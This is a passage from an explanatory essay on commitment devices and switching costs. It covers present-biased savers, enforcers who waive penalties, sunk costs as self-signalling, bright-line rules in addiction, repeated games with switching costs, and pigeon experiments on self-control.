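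Surveys of employees give mixed support for side-bet theory. *Becker's Side-Bet Theory of Commitment Revisited* (1997) discusses a 1990 meta-analysis of 50 studies, in which Cohen and Lowenberg found little support for the theory but also saw severe limitations in how researchers had measured commitment. *Side-Bet Theory and the Three-Component Model of Organizational Commitment* (2004) found more support. Among 202 employees, all seven kinds of side bet were correlated with a stronger sense that leaving would mean a large sacrifice. Both measures came from the same questionnaire, so the correlations are better evidence that people know what they would lose than that the loss makes them stay.

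### Why the enforcer may let her off

A charge only works if someone will impose it. Suppose the saver promises her brother 5 if she takes money out before December. In June, using the money for a holiday would be worth 7 to her, and staying at home would be worth 4. If the promise stands, she stays at home and her brother gets nothing. So she offers him 1 to release her from it. He accepts, since 1 is better than nothing, and she goes on holiday and is left with 6. Any payment between 0 and 3 would leave them both better off than if she stayed at home.

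Promising her brother a larger sum, such as 500, doesn't help, because he knows he would never collect it and would still release her for 1. If the charge is below the switching gain, she pays it and switches, and if it is above, both of them would rather cancel it for some smaller payment. A sophisticated saver foresees in January that the promise would leave her with 7, by her January values, minus whatever she pays her brother, so she does better without it.

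The brother may also waive the charge without asking for anything in return, perhaps because he feels bad about taking the 5 she owes him after her holiday. If she knew in June that he would waive it, she never faced a switching cost.

So the enforcer needs some reason to refuse. The brother might care more about her getting a flat than about the 1. A bank might refuse because it expects other customers to ask if it releases one. She could also name a charity as the recipient and have her brother only report whether she has withdrawn money. Then he has no claim to sell, though she can still pay him to keep quiet. Sometimes the bargaining takes longer than the temptation lasts. Bryan and colleagues note that for such a contract to be legally binding, the enforcer must receive something in return, although in principle a peppercorn is enough.

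It helps if the enforcer has some discretion. If the roof leaks, her brother can release her, as she would have wanted in January. But he has to be able to tell whether she wants to be released to fix the roof or to take a holiday, and in June she has a strong incentive to claim that the roof is leaking even if it isn't.

Even a strict enforcer may fail to hold her to her plan if she can do business elsewhere. Suppose one bank has locked her savings until December, and another will lend her the price of the holiday with those savings as security. In December she uses up the savings to repay the loan, and the interest costs her a further 2. In June she counts that interest as only 1, so the holiday is worth 6 to her after interest and she borrows. By her January values she ends up with 5, whereas with an open account she would have withdrawn the money and got 7.

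Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, model firms that contract with present-biased consumers who underestimate their own bias. They prove that when consumers can sign with several firms at once, as they can with credit cards, they can undo any earlier commitment, so no firm provides one. Consumers then spend exactly what they would if all their money were in an ordinary account that they could draw on at any time, and longer contracts don't change this.

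The outcome is very different if consumers can deal with only one firm at a time. In one of Gottlieb and Zhang's examples, a naive consumer with a beta of one half has a total income of 1 over three periods. A firm offers her about 0.30 in the first period. In the second, she can take another 0.30 and get 0.09 in the third, or take nothing and get 1.85 in the third. She signs because she expects to wait for the 1.85, but when the second period comes, she takes the 0.30. The firm counts on her impatience because it could not afford to pay the 1.85. If she could borrow from another firm in the second period, she would wait, collect the 1.85 and repay the loan, so a firm that expected this would never make the offer.

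Firms that compete for her pass the benefit of such contracts on to her. In a long contract she faces a similar choice every period, and each time she postpones the lean period by one more. Her consumption is therefore smooth until the last period, which matters less and less as the contract gets longer. Gottlieb and Zhang conclude that with exclusive contracts the welfare loss from present bias shrinks towards zero, provided firms know how present-biased each consumer is. Exclusivity is a reasonable assumption for car insurance, since nobody can claim twice for the same loss, but much less reasonable for most borrowing.

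Being free to leave one firm's contract for another's is different from holding several contracts at once. When contracts are short, the freedom to leave can help strongly present-biased consumers, because firms won't lend to people who can walk away, which keeps these consumers from borrowing too much. This advantage disappears when contracts are long enough.

### Costs that nobody else collects

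Plenty of people try to bind themselves without any outside party. Bryan and colleagues call an arrangement soft if breaking it has no large economic consequences, and give the example of a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Writing in 2009, they thought soft commitments more common than ones with money at stake, but found very little satisfactory theory to explain them. The difficulty is that the person who would impose the cost is also the one who would pay it, and she can let herself off more easily than any brother could. So if a cost is to hold her, it has to be a loss that she can't cancel just by deciding to. (Whether a resolution can bind her without any cost is a separate dispute.)

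One thing she could lose is her good opinion of her own willpower. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model of this in 2004, which Hong and Zhao (2015), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device*, summarise. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person isn't sure how strong her will is. She has a fair idea while she is being tempted, but later she forgets how it felt. She does remember what she did.
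2. Later selves therefore judge her willpower by her past behaviour.
3. If she has held out so far, she expects to succeed again and makes the effort. If she has given in, the effort seems pointless and she stops trying.
4. Giving in today therefore costs her some of her future self-restraint.

Suppose the saver would gain 3 by breaking her rule this month, and that all her future saving is worth 8, which she discounts to 4. If one lapse would end the saving, she would lose 4 by lapsing, so she keeps to the rule. If it would only halve the chance that she carries on, she would lose 2, so she gives in. The strength of the rule therefore depends on how much a lapse reveals about her. Taking money out for a leaking roof reveals very little, so a personal rule can allow a justified change without penalty, unlike a bank's withdrawal fee.

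A weak-willed person can benefit too. Hong and Zhao point out that in this model she may hold out just as a strong-willed person would, which keeps her later selves trying. This depends on her not remembering clearly how close she came to giving in. If she did, she would learn nothing from having held out.

Bright-line rules don't depend on forgetting. These are personal rules with a sharp boundary, such as "no cigarettes", where a minor lapse sets off a full relapse. The psychologist George Ainslie described the pattern in 1992. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, explains why later selves might react so strongly to something so small. In Dong's model, past use of a drug builds up a stock, $s$:

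$$s_{t+1} = \rho s_t + a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is today's use, and $\rho < 1$ is the share of the stock that carries over to the next period. A larger stock makes the consumer feel worse and the next dose more tempting. The consumer is sophisticated, and each self chooses how much to use based on the current stock.

Now suppose that later selves will use little as long as the stock stays at or below a certain line, and will use heavily for good once it is above. Today's self then has a strong reason not to cross the line. Dong calculates the extra cost that a present-biased consumer bears when she uses one more unit:

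$$(1-\beta)\,\delta\,w_a\,Z'(s)$$

In this formula, $w_a$ is what one more unit of the drug is worth to her today, $\delta$ is the ordinary discount for one period's delay, and $Z'(s)$ measures how strongly tomorrow's self reacts to today's lapse. The cost is small if tomorrow's self would hardly react, but the reaction can be very large at a bright line. If beta is 1, the cost is zero because the selves have no conflict.

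Dong proves that a consumer who gives enough weight to the long run needs a bright-line rule to avoid excessive use. Without one, she ends up using excessively even if she starts from a low stock. The rule works only if she starts below the line, so it comes too late for a heavy user. In Dong's version of the model for naive consumers, they never adopt such rules.

A single lapse has to lead to a relapse, because if she could count on going back to the line afterwards, she could cross it a little every day and it wouldn't restrain her. The relapse also has to be something the later self would really choose. For a line that permits some use, Dong shows that this requires her to be exactly indifferent between staying at the line and bingeing. If she preferred to stay, then after a small lapse the next self would just cut back. But because she is indifferent, any unexpected extra craving makes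 her binge, and under the rule she doesn't return to the line.

A rule of total abstinence holds up better. A drinker who allows herself two glasses can make up for a third by drinking less the next day, but later selves can't undo a breach of abstinence. So the threat of relapse is credible even if she clearly prefers to abstain, and a small craving won't make her drink. Dong suggests this might be why more than 90 per cent of addiction treatment programmes in the United States aim at abstinence. Another possible reason is that abstinence is easier to check.

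Relapse is permanent in Dong's model, but not in all such models. Dong cites one by Bernheim and colleagues (2015) in which a binge after a lapse lasts at most two periods. That seems closer to how many dieters behave.

A person can also influence her later self by spending money or effort that she won't get back. People respond to such sunk costs even though, as the saver's joining fee showed, the costs are the same whatever they choose later. Ho, Png and Reza (2018), in *Sunk cost fallacy in driving the world's costliest cars*, studied Singapore, where government policy changed how much of a new car's price was sunk. They estimate that between 2009 and 2013 the policy was associated with 86 kilometres more driving a month, or 5.6 per cent. Their model predicts that the effect fades over time.

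Economics textbooks treat it as a fallacy to consider sunk costs when making a decision. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1993 that doing so could be useful, because someone who hates to waste money can pay for the gym in advance to get herself to go. Nozick took the hatred of waste as given, but Hong and Zhao explain why a forward-looking person might consider sunk costs.

In a numerical example of their model, a woman with a beta of one half has started an evening course. Passing is worth 20 to her. In the first weeks she learns whether her chance of passing is 80 per cent or 40 per cent. By spring she has forgotten which it was, but she remembers what she did in the autumn. She must then decide whether to finish the course, which will take an effort equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20.

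1. In spring she counts a pass at half its value. If she believes her chance is 80 per cent, finishing is worth 8 to her, so there is a 40 per cent probability that the effort is low enough. If she believes it is 40 per cent, finishing is worth 4, and the probability is only 20 per cent.
2. In the autumn she thinks this is too low. The effort and the pass are both in the future then, so she would like her spring self to accept twice as much effort, up to 16 if her chance is good and up to 8 if it is poor.
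3. She therefore wants her spring self to be confident. Leaving herself an encouraging note won't work, because she would want to write the same note if her chance were poor.
4. Instead, she buys an expensive satchel, which does nothing for her chance of passing. Being thought a good student in spring is worth 1 to her in the autumn if her chance really is good, and only 0.2 if it is poor. So a satchel that costs slightly more than 0.2 is worth buying only if her chance is good.
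5. In spring she sees the satchel, works out that her chance must have been good, and is twice as likely to finish as she would be without it.

Hong and Zhao's own examples include a gangster's painful tattoos. Neither the tattoos nor the satchel is a switching cost, because someone who quits loses nothing that she hasn't already lost. The satchel makes its buyer more optimistic about finishing, which reduces what she would gain by quitting. If beta were 1, she wouldn't buy it, because her two selves would agree and she could therefore trust the note.

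Hong and Zhao contrast this with a 2011 model by Baliga and Ely, in which sunk costs matter even to people with stable preferences. In that model, a person forgets how promising a project was but reasons that she would not have paid so much to start a poor one.

*Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (Hong, Huang and Zhao, 2019) develops the model further and reports a laboratory experiment whose results were consistent with it. It adds that when present bias is mild, a sunk cost may instead help the successive selves coordinate. *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* (Jain and Chen, 2023) reports another experiment, which found that sunk costs could leave people better off by making them work harder. That finding would fit Nozick's view just as well, since people who simply hate waste would also work harder.

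### Ways round the cost

The locked account failed because the lock covered only withdrawals, so she could still take a loan from another bank. To keep her where she is, the charge has to reach the commitment threshold for every action open to her. If she prefers even one uncharged action to staying, she won't stay, however large the other charges are.

A person who escapes a switching cost may end up doing something worse than the original temptation. For example, a smoker might promise to pay a friend 5 for every cigarette she smokes. When the craving comes, a cigarette is worth 3 to her, a cigar 2 and abstaining 0. The promise lowers the value of a cigarette to −2, so she smokes a cigar instead. If a cigarette was worth −4 and a cigar −6 by her earlier preferences, then by those preferences she would have done better without the promise.

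If she widened the promise to cover nicotine in any form, she would also have to pay for using nicotine patches, which might be her best hope of quitting. The saver faces the same trade-off between a narrow fine on holidays, which is easy to get round, and a general switching cost, which also penalizes changes that both selves want. Even a broad charge for taking money out of the fund doesn't stop her from putting less in.

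The agent can also change course and maintain that she hasn't. A saver who planned to save for a home may have persuaded herself by June that a camper van is a kind of home. She only has to convince herself if the rule is a personal one, whereas someone else who collects the charge must also be convinced, though that person often has only her word to go on. If she sincerely believes that this holiday was a special case, breaking her personal rule doesn't damage her opinion of her willpower, so she suffers no penalty. Allowing exceptions for emergencies such as a leaking roof makes this easier, because she can start to treat other spending as an emergency.

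A more precise plan leaves less to argue about. A drinker can debate whether her third glass was a full one, but she would find it much harder to debate whether she drank at all. The saver might promise to have a certain balance in her account on 30 June. But a target that is easy to check can also be easy to fake. She could spend the money in May, borrow enough on 29 June to reach the balance, and repay the loan on 1 July.

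## Many chances to switch: short periods, deadlines and small costs

The student with the maths tutor had one chance to change her booking. But people can drop most plans on any day, so how well a given cost works also depends on how much time is left and how often they get to decide.

Suppose a woman signs up for 28 days of Italian lessons at an arts centre that also teaches pottery. At the start she values a day of Italian 3 more than a day of pottery. Partway through the course her preferences change permanently, and she then values a day of pottery 2 more than a day of Italian. She can change classes any morning, and each change costs 10.

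If she counts all the remaining days, changing with $n$ days left gains her $2n$, so at a switching cost of 10 she changes if more than five days are left. Her commitment threshold is 56 on the first morning and falls by 2 a day. A cost of 10 therefore holds her only if the shift comes in the last five days. By then she is in lock-in, a state in which no remaining gain is large enough to justify the switching cost. The prospect of lock-in doesn't stop her from changing earlier. With six days left, she knows that changing won't be worth it tomorrow, which is, if anything, a reason to change today.

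Now suppose that each self cares only about the time until she can next decide. If she decides every morning, she compares a gain of 2 with a cost of 10 and never changes, even on the first morning. If the centre allows changes only on Mondays, she compares 14 with 10 and changes. So having fewer chances to change makes her more likely to do it. (The Monday rule also has an opposite effect, because she can't act on a mood that comes on Tuesday and is gone by Saturday.)

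Hardly anyone cares only about today, but a naive person with present bias can behave as if she did. Andre, Heidhues and colleagues (2026), in *Procrastination and Competition Failure*, model consumers who can switch to a cheaper provider at regular intervals and wrongly expect to be patient in future. Applied to the pottery class, with a beta of one half on everything after the moment of decision, their reasoning goes like this:

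- If she can change daily, changing now costs 10. Waiting until tomorrow costs half of the 2 she would miss and half of the 10 she would pay then, which makes 6. She waits, and tomorrow she reasons the same way.
- If she can change weekly, waiting costs half of 14 and half of 10, which makes 12. She changes now.

Leaving out ordinary discounting, she stays if

$$g\,W \le \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,s,$$

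where $g$ is the gain per day, $W$ the number of days between chances to change, and $s$ the switching cost. With a beta of one half, the right-hand side is just $s$, so she compares the gain up to her next chance with the whole cost. The condition also explains how a tiny cost can hold someone. However small $s$ is, she stays if her chances to change come close enough together.

This works only because she is wrong about what she will do tomorrow. A sophisticated woman with the same beta would tolerate a delay of at most five days, because a sixth would bring the cost of waiting to 11. One of her first six selves would therefore switch, early in the course. The consumers Andre and colleagues describe are also putting off something they have wanted all along, so the switching cost doesn't help them.

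### Moods that pass

Suppose instead she knows that her liking for pottery will last only five days. She will want to return to Italian afterwards, which costs another 10, so the two switches would cost 20 in all. Five days of pottery are worth only 10 more to her than five days of Italian, so she stays with Italian. If she expects to switch back, she switches only when her new preference will last more than ten days.

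However, she won't always go back to Italian. Once the mood has passed, Italian is again worth 3 more a day, so going back is worth the 10 only if at least four days are left. The next table shows what she does if she foresees this and judges the remaining days by her preferences during the mood.

| Days left when a five-day mood begins | Does she return to Italian afterwards? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
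| 9 to 28 | Yes, so changing costs 20 in all | stays, because she would gain only 10 |
| 6 to 8 | No, so changing costs 10 | changes, because she gains between 12 and 16 |
| 5 or fewer | No time is left | stays, because she would gain at most 10 |

A lasting shift in preferences leads to a switch despite the cost if it comes on any of the first 23 days, while a five-day mood does so only if it begins on one of three days near the end.

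Again, this depends on foresight. If the mood comes early and she thinks it will last, she switches at once and pays another 10 to switch back five days later. By her original preferences, she has also lost 15 by missing five days of Italian.

### When the other player has to give in

Game theorists have studied small switching costs and frequent decisions mostly with two players. In *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, Lipman and Wang (2000) have two players repeat the same game for a fixed length of time $M$. The players can change their actions only at intervals of length $\Delta$, so there are $M/\Delta$ periods. Each period's payoff is $\Delta$ times the number in the payoff table, and every change of action costs $\varepsilon$. Shorter periods therefore have smaller payoffs, but the switching cost stays the same. Lipman and Wang concentrate on costs that are small compared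 with the payoff from the whole game but large compared with the payoff from a single period.

Let $g$ be the most that either player could gain per unit of time by changing action while the other does not. With $t$ periods left, changing gains at most $t\Delta g$, so if

$$t\,\Delta\,g < \varepsilon,$$

nobody changes. This is the same calculation as for the last days of the Italian course. It matters more in a game, because backward induction normally starts from last-period actions that don't depend on what happened before. With a switching cost, the players' last actions are simply the ones they chose the period before, and the usual argument breaks down at its first step.

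With two players, the lock-in can affect the game from the first day, rather than only in the last five days as it did with one person. For example, two musicians, Ana and Ben, rehearse together for 28 days. Each morning they each prepare either jazz or folk, and neither gets anything out of the day unless they prepare the same style. The daily payoffs are from one of Lipman and Wang's examples.

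| | Ben prepares jazz | Ben prepares folk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana prepares jazz | Ana 5, Ben 2 | 0 each |
| Ana prepares folk | 0 each | Ana 1, Ben 6 |

Without switching costs, this repeated game has many equilibria. They could play jazz every day, play folk every day, or take turns. Now suppose each change of style costs 10, and that Ana has been preparing jazz and Ben folk. Working backwards:

1. With fewer than five days left, neither gives in. Ben would gain 2 a day by moving to jazz and Ana 1 a day by moving to folk, and neither gain adds up to 10.
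2. With between five and ten days left, it is worth it for Ben to give in, but not for Ana.
3. With eleven days left, Ana would gain 11 by giving in if Ben were never going to move. But she knows that if she holds on today, Ben will move by tomorrow, and then she gets 5 a day. So she holds on. Since Ben will have to pay for the change anyway, he makes it today and gets an extra day of music.
4. The same reasoning applies with twelve days left, then thirteen, and so on back to the start.

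So Ana prepares jazz on the first day, and Ben joins her. He gets 2 a day, although folk would have given him 6. Ana gets her way because she has less to gain by giving in, which Lipman and Wang call a smaller "incentive to blink". Similarly, they prove that in larger games a player can secure her favourite outcome if any departure from it by the other player would hurt him at least as much as her.

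A small cost can be enough. In one example, both players prefer the same one of two equilibria, which gives each of them 4 instead of 2. The cost only has to exceed what a player would gain from one period in the better equilibrium instead of the worse one.

Switching costs can also make more complicated threats believable. In another example, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
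|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 3, 10 | −1, 4 |

Without switching costs the players choose Up and Left throughout. The column player would much prefer Down and Left. He can threaten to move to Right, stay there until the row player moves to Down, and then move back. Shortly before the end this threat is believable, and the row player gives in. One period earlier it isn't believable, because the column player knows she will give in next period anyway, and moving to Right now would only leave him with the cost of moving back. The woman in the Italian class ignores short moods for the same reason.

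If the −1 in this table is changed to 4, the threat works for the whole game, and the row player chooses Down from the start. In a game like this, it is hard to guess the effect of a switching cost from its size alone.

### A cost that also protects cheats

In a prisoners' dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play it a known number of times without switching costs, they defect in every round. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A switching cost seems to solve this, because two players who have been cooperating won't find it worthwhile to switch at the end.

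But earlier cooperation depends on the threat of punishment, and punishing also means changing one's action. Lipman and Wang compare the incentive to cheat, which is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, with the incentive to punish, which is what she gains by no longer cooperating with someone who defects.

| Daily payoff | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
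| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 5 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |
| Incentive to cheat | 1 | 2 |
| Incentive to punish | 2 | 1 |

Suppose again that there are 28 days and changing costs 10. In Game 1, a player gains from cheating only if more than ten days are left, even if the other player doesn't punish her. The other player gains from punishing her as long as more than five days are left. So whenever a player might be tempted to cheat, she knows the other would punish her, and they can cooperate until the last day.

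In Game 2 these numbers are reversed. With between five and ten days left, a player gains by cheating but not by punishing. Each player therefore wants to start defecting just before the other becomes unwilling to respond. Because both foresee this, cooperation unravels back to the first day.

Lipman and Wang prove that when switching costs are small and periods are short, the players can sustain cooperation throughout if the incentive to punish is larger than the incentive to cheat, and always defect if it is smaller. Even in Game 1 they may fail to cooperate, because defecting every day is still an equilibrium. A larger switching cost doesn't produce cooperation in Game 2. If it is so large that nobody ever switches, the players in effect choose once, and both choose to defect.

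### Games without a last day

These arguments all work backward from the end of the game. If the Italian course went on forever and the woman counted every future day equally, no finite cost would stop her from switching after a lasting change in her preferences. But in *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games*, Lipman and Wang (2009) find that small costs can matter a great deal even when the game has no end. Their effect again depends mainly on how large they are relative to one period's payoff.

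Patient players can reach the same range of outcomes with a switching cost as without one if the cost is negligible next to one period's payoff, but a large cost changes the range. Suppose two players get 3 each if they both choose A, 1 each if they both choose B, and nothing if they fail to match. Without switching costs, patient players always end up with equal averages of at least 0.75, because each can guarantee that much by varying her choice unpredictably. With large switching costs, varying her choice loses her more than it gains, so the other player can hold her to nothing. Players can also waste some of their earnings by switching back and forth, which makes unequal results possible. A player loses the protection of unpredictability whenever the cost exceeds the largest gain she could plausibly make over two periods.

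Lipman and Wang also point out that players can undo the effect of short periods by treating a block of periods as one and changing their actions only between blocks. A single person can do something similar. If the woman in the Italian class looks only as far as her next decision and habitually reviews her plans only on Mondays, she is back to comparing 14 with 10, even though the centre would let her change daily.

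Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024) give a more recent general treatment in *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs*. They keep the length of a period fixed and add more periods, which suits, say, an inspector who travels between sites every day. They find that a higher switching cost can benefit a player in a finite game or when players discount the future, because the others know that she won't change her action and have to adapt to it. In an infinite game without discounting, a higher cost never helps her.

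The one-person case also depends on whether the number of days increases or only the number of decisions. Doubling the length of the Italian course doubles what a far-sighted woman gains by switching on the first morning, so the same switching cost is less likely to deter her. Deciding twice a day instead of once doesn't increase the total gain, and it makes a short-sighted woman even less likely to switch.

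### Costs that rise towards a deadline

Sometimes only the final choice matters, and the cost of changing it rises as the deadline approaches. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) studies two players in this position. Both announce what they intend to do and can change their minds as often as they like, but they incur a switching cost each time.

Their main example is a firm that may enter a new market and an incumbent that may fight the entry, for instance by investing in extra capacity. The incumbent's payoff is listed first.

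| | Entry | No entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Don't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If the incumbent could bind itself first, it would fight, and the entrant would stay out. If the entrant could bind itself first, it would enter, and the incumbent would put up with it. Caruana and Einav don't assume that either can go first. Time runs from 0 to 20, the firms take turns every hundredth of a unit, and changing an announcement at time $t$ costs $t$. The first announcements are free. They solve the game from the end:

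1. After time 10, nobody changes. The largest gain open to anyone is the 10 that the entrant saves by leaving a market where the incumbent is fighting.
2. Between 5 and 10, an entrant that faces a fight leaves. No other change is worth its cost.
3. Just before 5, an incumbent that faces entry starts to fight. This costs it slightly less than 5, but it drives the entrant out and raises the incumbent's payoff from 5 to 10.
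4. Before that, an entrant that has announced entry expects this and withdraws at once, while withdrawing is cheaper.

The entrant therefore stays out from the beginning. The incumbent gets 12 without fighting, which is more than it could get by binding itself first. Neither firm ever changes its announcement or pays anything.

The entrant would not gain by waiting until time 5, when the incumbent can no longer afford to start a fight, because entering is worth only 3 to the entrant and by then costs at least 5. The entrant could afford to enter before time 3, but the incumbent could then still respond.

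The outcome depends on which firm has less to gain from backing down, because that firm can commit itself earlier, just as Ana could. If both firms were in the market and fighting, the incumbent would gain 3 by stopping and the entrant would gain 10 by leaving, so the incumbent can commit earlier. If the incumbent had more to gain than the entrant, the entrant would enter and the incumbent would not fight.

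Caruana and Einav call this a "commitment ladder". Players can change freely early on, are then bound to some positions but not others, and are bound at the end. They also prove that with two players it doesn't matter who moves when, as long as both can move often enough. With three or more players, the order can matter however often they move.

A single person can face a rising cost too. Suppose a traveller has booked a walking holiday, and changing it to a beach holiday costs nothing today and 1 more with each week that passes. If she comes to value the beach holiday 5 more than the walking one, she changes if this happens in the first five weeks and keeps the walking holiday if it happens later. As in the Italian course, where the cost stayed the same but the gain shrank, the plan is safe from late shifts in preference but not from early ones.

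Between two players, the difference between these arrangements can matter a lot. Caruana and Einav give an example in which one player does best with Up whatever the other does:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 13, 3 | 1, 10 |
| Down | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If she announces Up from the start, the other player chooses Right and she gets 1. So she announces Down and waits until a change costs 7. Moving from Left to Right would then gain him no more than it costs, so he stays at Left if he is there. She moves to Up and gets 13 − 7 = 6. He chooses Left because, if he were at Right, she would stay at Down and he would get nothing. This only works if the final choice is all that counts. If payoffs arrived every day, as in Lipman and Wang's model, she would lose too much by waiting at Down, so she would play Up throughout.

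### From two players to one person's selves

Neither Lipman and Wang nor Caruana and Einav model anyone whose preferences change. Their results might extend to such a person, since He and Zhou treat a person's successive selves as the players of a game, but that is an inference. There seems to be no published model of one agent who faces a general preference shift and a fixed switching cost at many decision points.

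Two models come close. The consumers in the model by Andre and colleagues repeatedly face a switching cost, but their problem is present bias, and they haven't chosen the cost to bind themselves. In *Temptation and Commitment*, Attanasio, Kovacs and Moran model savers who choose illiquid assets for protection from temptation, even when liquid assets pay more. These savers want commitment, but their preferences are stable and include a dislike of being tempted.

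The lock-in in the last days carries over easily because it depends only on how the gain from switching compares with the cost, but its spread to earlier days is harder to carry over. Ana could hold on with eleven days left because Ben was about to give in. After a lasting shift in preferences, the woman in the Italian class has nobody to wait for. An early self has a similar reason to stay only if she expects a later self to reverse the change.

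The payoffs also differ. Ana doesn't care what Ben pays, but one self's payment usually comes out of money the other selves would have had. That was my only assumption in the passing-mood example, when the woman counted the 10 that a later self would pay to switch back. If she ignored that 10, a six-day mood would be enough to make her switch, rather than an eleven-day one.

An earlier self also can't punish a later one for breaking the plan, because by then she has no more moves. She can only arrange a cost in advance. Later selves can respond to a lapse, as they do under Dong's bright-line rules, where one lapse leads to a relapse. But the prisoners' dilemma suggests that a switching cost could weaken this kind of rule. Suppose a runner goes out every morning because she believes she would give up altogether if she missed one run. She then joins a club and pays a deposit of 10, which she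 loses if she gives up. After a missed run, giving up would gain her 6, so without the deposit she would give up. With it, she runs again the next day. She can now miss a run without ending the habit, and she probably will on a wet morning. The deposit makes her less likely to give up but more likely to miss runs.

The number of decision-makers also differs, because Ana and Ben each make all their own decisions for four weeks, while each of the woman's selves decides only once. In *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), a mathematical study of such selves, each decision-maker can commit only for a very short time and so has hardly any influence on the outcome. A switching cost gives every self more influence, because her successors have to pay to undo what she does. This helps the self who made the plan, but it equally helps a self who abandons it. If the woman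 changes to pottery with eight days left, the cost meant to keep her in Italian stops her from returning to it for the last three days.

A person whose preferences go back and forth for years may be most like a government that two parties take turns running. *Electoral competition with costly policy changes* (Gersbach, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) models two such parties. Each inherits the other's policy, and everyone bears a cost that grows with the size of any change. A party's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its favourite one. If each unit of change cost $c$, a party that considered only the current term would stop $c/2$ short of its favourite, because going further would cost more than it gained. With favourites at 0.2 and 0.8 and $c$ equal to 0.2, policy would move between 0.3 and 0.7. The parties in the full model also consider later terms, including what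 it will cost them when the other party moves the policy back. In the long run, each settles on a policy more moderate than its favourite and doesn't change it while in office.

A person who is frugal in some months and extravagant in others might settle into a similar pattern, with each self stopping short of what she would most like. The comparison is loose, because a party still cares about policy while it is out of office, and a frugal self may not exist during the extravagant months. The pattern also requires a cost that grows with the size of the change. With a fixed charge like the arts centre's, a self who looks only at the present either stays where she is or pays the 10 and switches to exactly what she wants.

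## Experiments with pigeons and people

Few experiments on commitment use a switching cost. Most remove the tempting option or penalize it regardless of what the subject was doing before. Two studies of savings come closest, because participants lost money only if they left a plan they had chosen. The animal experiments are still a good place to start, because pigeons don't commit themselves to please the experimenter and the same bird can face the same choice hundreds of times.

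### Removing the small reward

In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered hungry pigeons two lit keys. Pecking one gave two seconds of grain immediately, and pecking the other gave four seconds of grain after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. One led, after a delay of $T$ seconds, to the same two options, and the other led, after the same delay, to the larger reward only. The pigeons chose to have both options when $T$ was short, and then took the smaller reward, but they chose the key that led only to the larger reward when $T$ was long.

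A common formula for how animals value delayed food predicts the reversal:

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

Here $A$ is the amount of food, $D$ is the delay in seconds, and $k$ measures how impatient the animal is. If $k$ is 1, the small reward is worth 2 when the bird can have it at once, and the large one is worth 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. Ten seconds earlier, the small one is worth 0.18 and the large one 0.27. The ranking changes when $T$ is three seconds. In the beta model, it would change as soon as the small reward was no longer immediate, so the pigeons' behaviour at short delays fits the hyperbolic curve better.

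A pigeon can learn to commit from past results, without predicting that it would later choose the smaller reward. Over many trials, one of the first two keys has regularly led to a little grain and the other to a lot. A pigeon that chooses based on these results makes the same choice that backward induction would recommend. People may sometimes do the same. *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment* (Zhang and Greiner, 2020) cites an argument by Laibson that even naive people may adopt commitments if they go by how things turned out for them before.

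The birds could not reverse their first choice, so the experiment did not measure how large a switching cost would have kept them from doing so.

### Punishing it instead

Twenty-four years later, in *Commitment using punishment* (1996), the same two researchers, Green and Rachlin, left the small reward available but followed it with a long blackout. They first adjusted the rewards and delays until each pigeon, choosing between two outcomes at a time, preferred the small early reward to the large late one, and the large late one to the small early one followed by a blackout.

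Then the birds chose between two pairs of options. Both pairs contained the large reward and the small one, but in one pair the small reward came with the blackout. The longer the delay between this choice and the choice of reward, the more the pigeons preferred the pair with the blackout. They were choosing to be penalized if they later took the small reward, much as a smoker does when she promises a friend money for every cigarette she smokes.

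The blackout was a penalty on one option, not a switching cost. A bird that had picked the punished pair hadn't yet picked either reward, so it had nothing to switch from. To test a switching cost, the experimenters would have had to let the bird start on either reward and then darken the chamber if it changed to the other.

The pigeons preferred the large reward to the small one with a blackout, so the punishment should have deterred them from taking the small one. Yet they occasionally took it anyway. An agent who simply compares the punishment with the gain would never do this. Perhaps the pigeons' preferences varied from trial to trial, so that the blackout was sometimes too short to deter them. Or perhaps they sometimes pecked without considering the blackout at all, as Shefrin's account of fast, automatic choice would suggest.

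If people sometimes cancel despite a penalty, its size matters even above the commitment threshold. The student who booked a maths tutor got 10 whether cancelling cost 5 or 500, because she never cancelled. Suppose instead that she cancels without thinking on one Saturday in twenty. By her Monday values, she then averages 9.55 with a cost of 5 and about −15 with a cost of 500.

### Thirty-one pecks

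In *Soft commitment* (1995), Siegel and Rachlin removed the penalty too. Four pigeons chose between 2.5 seconds of grain after a 0.5-second delay and 4.5 seconds of grain after a 3.5-second delay. When a single peck determined the reward, they preferred the smaller one. The researchers then required 31 pecks. The first 30 could go on either key in any order, and only the last determined which reward the bird got. All four pigeons now obtained the larger reward much more often, by starting on its key and staying there.

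The pigeons could change keys without making extra pecks, so there was no switching cost. Siegel and Rachlin called the birds' persistence soft commitment, as opposed to strict commitment, in which the bird can't switch.

A simpler explanation is that 30 extra pecks take time. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, group this experiment with others in which longer delays to both rewards made animals favour the larger one. The formula shows how this could work. If 30 pecks take ten seconds and $k$ is again 1, the small reward is worth 0.22 and the large one 0.31 at the first peck.

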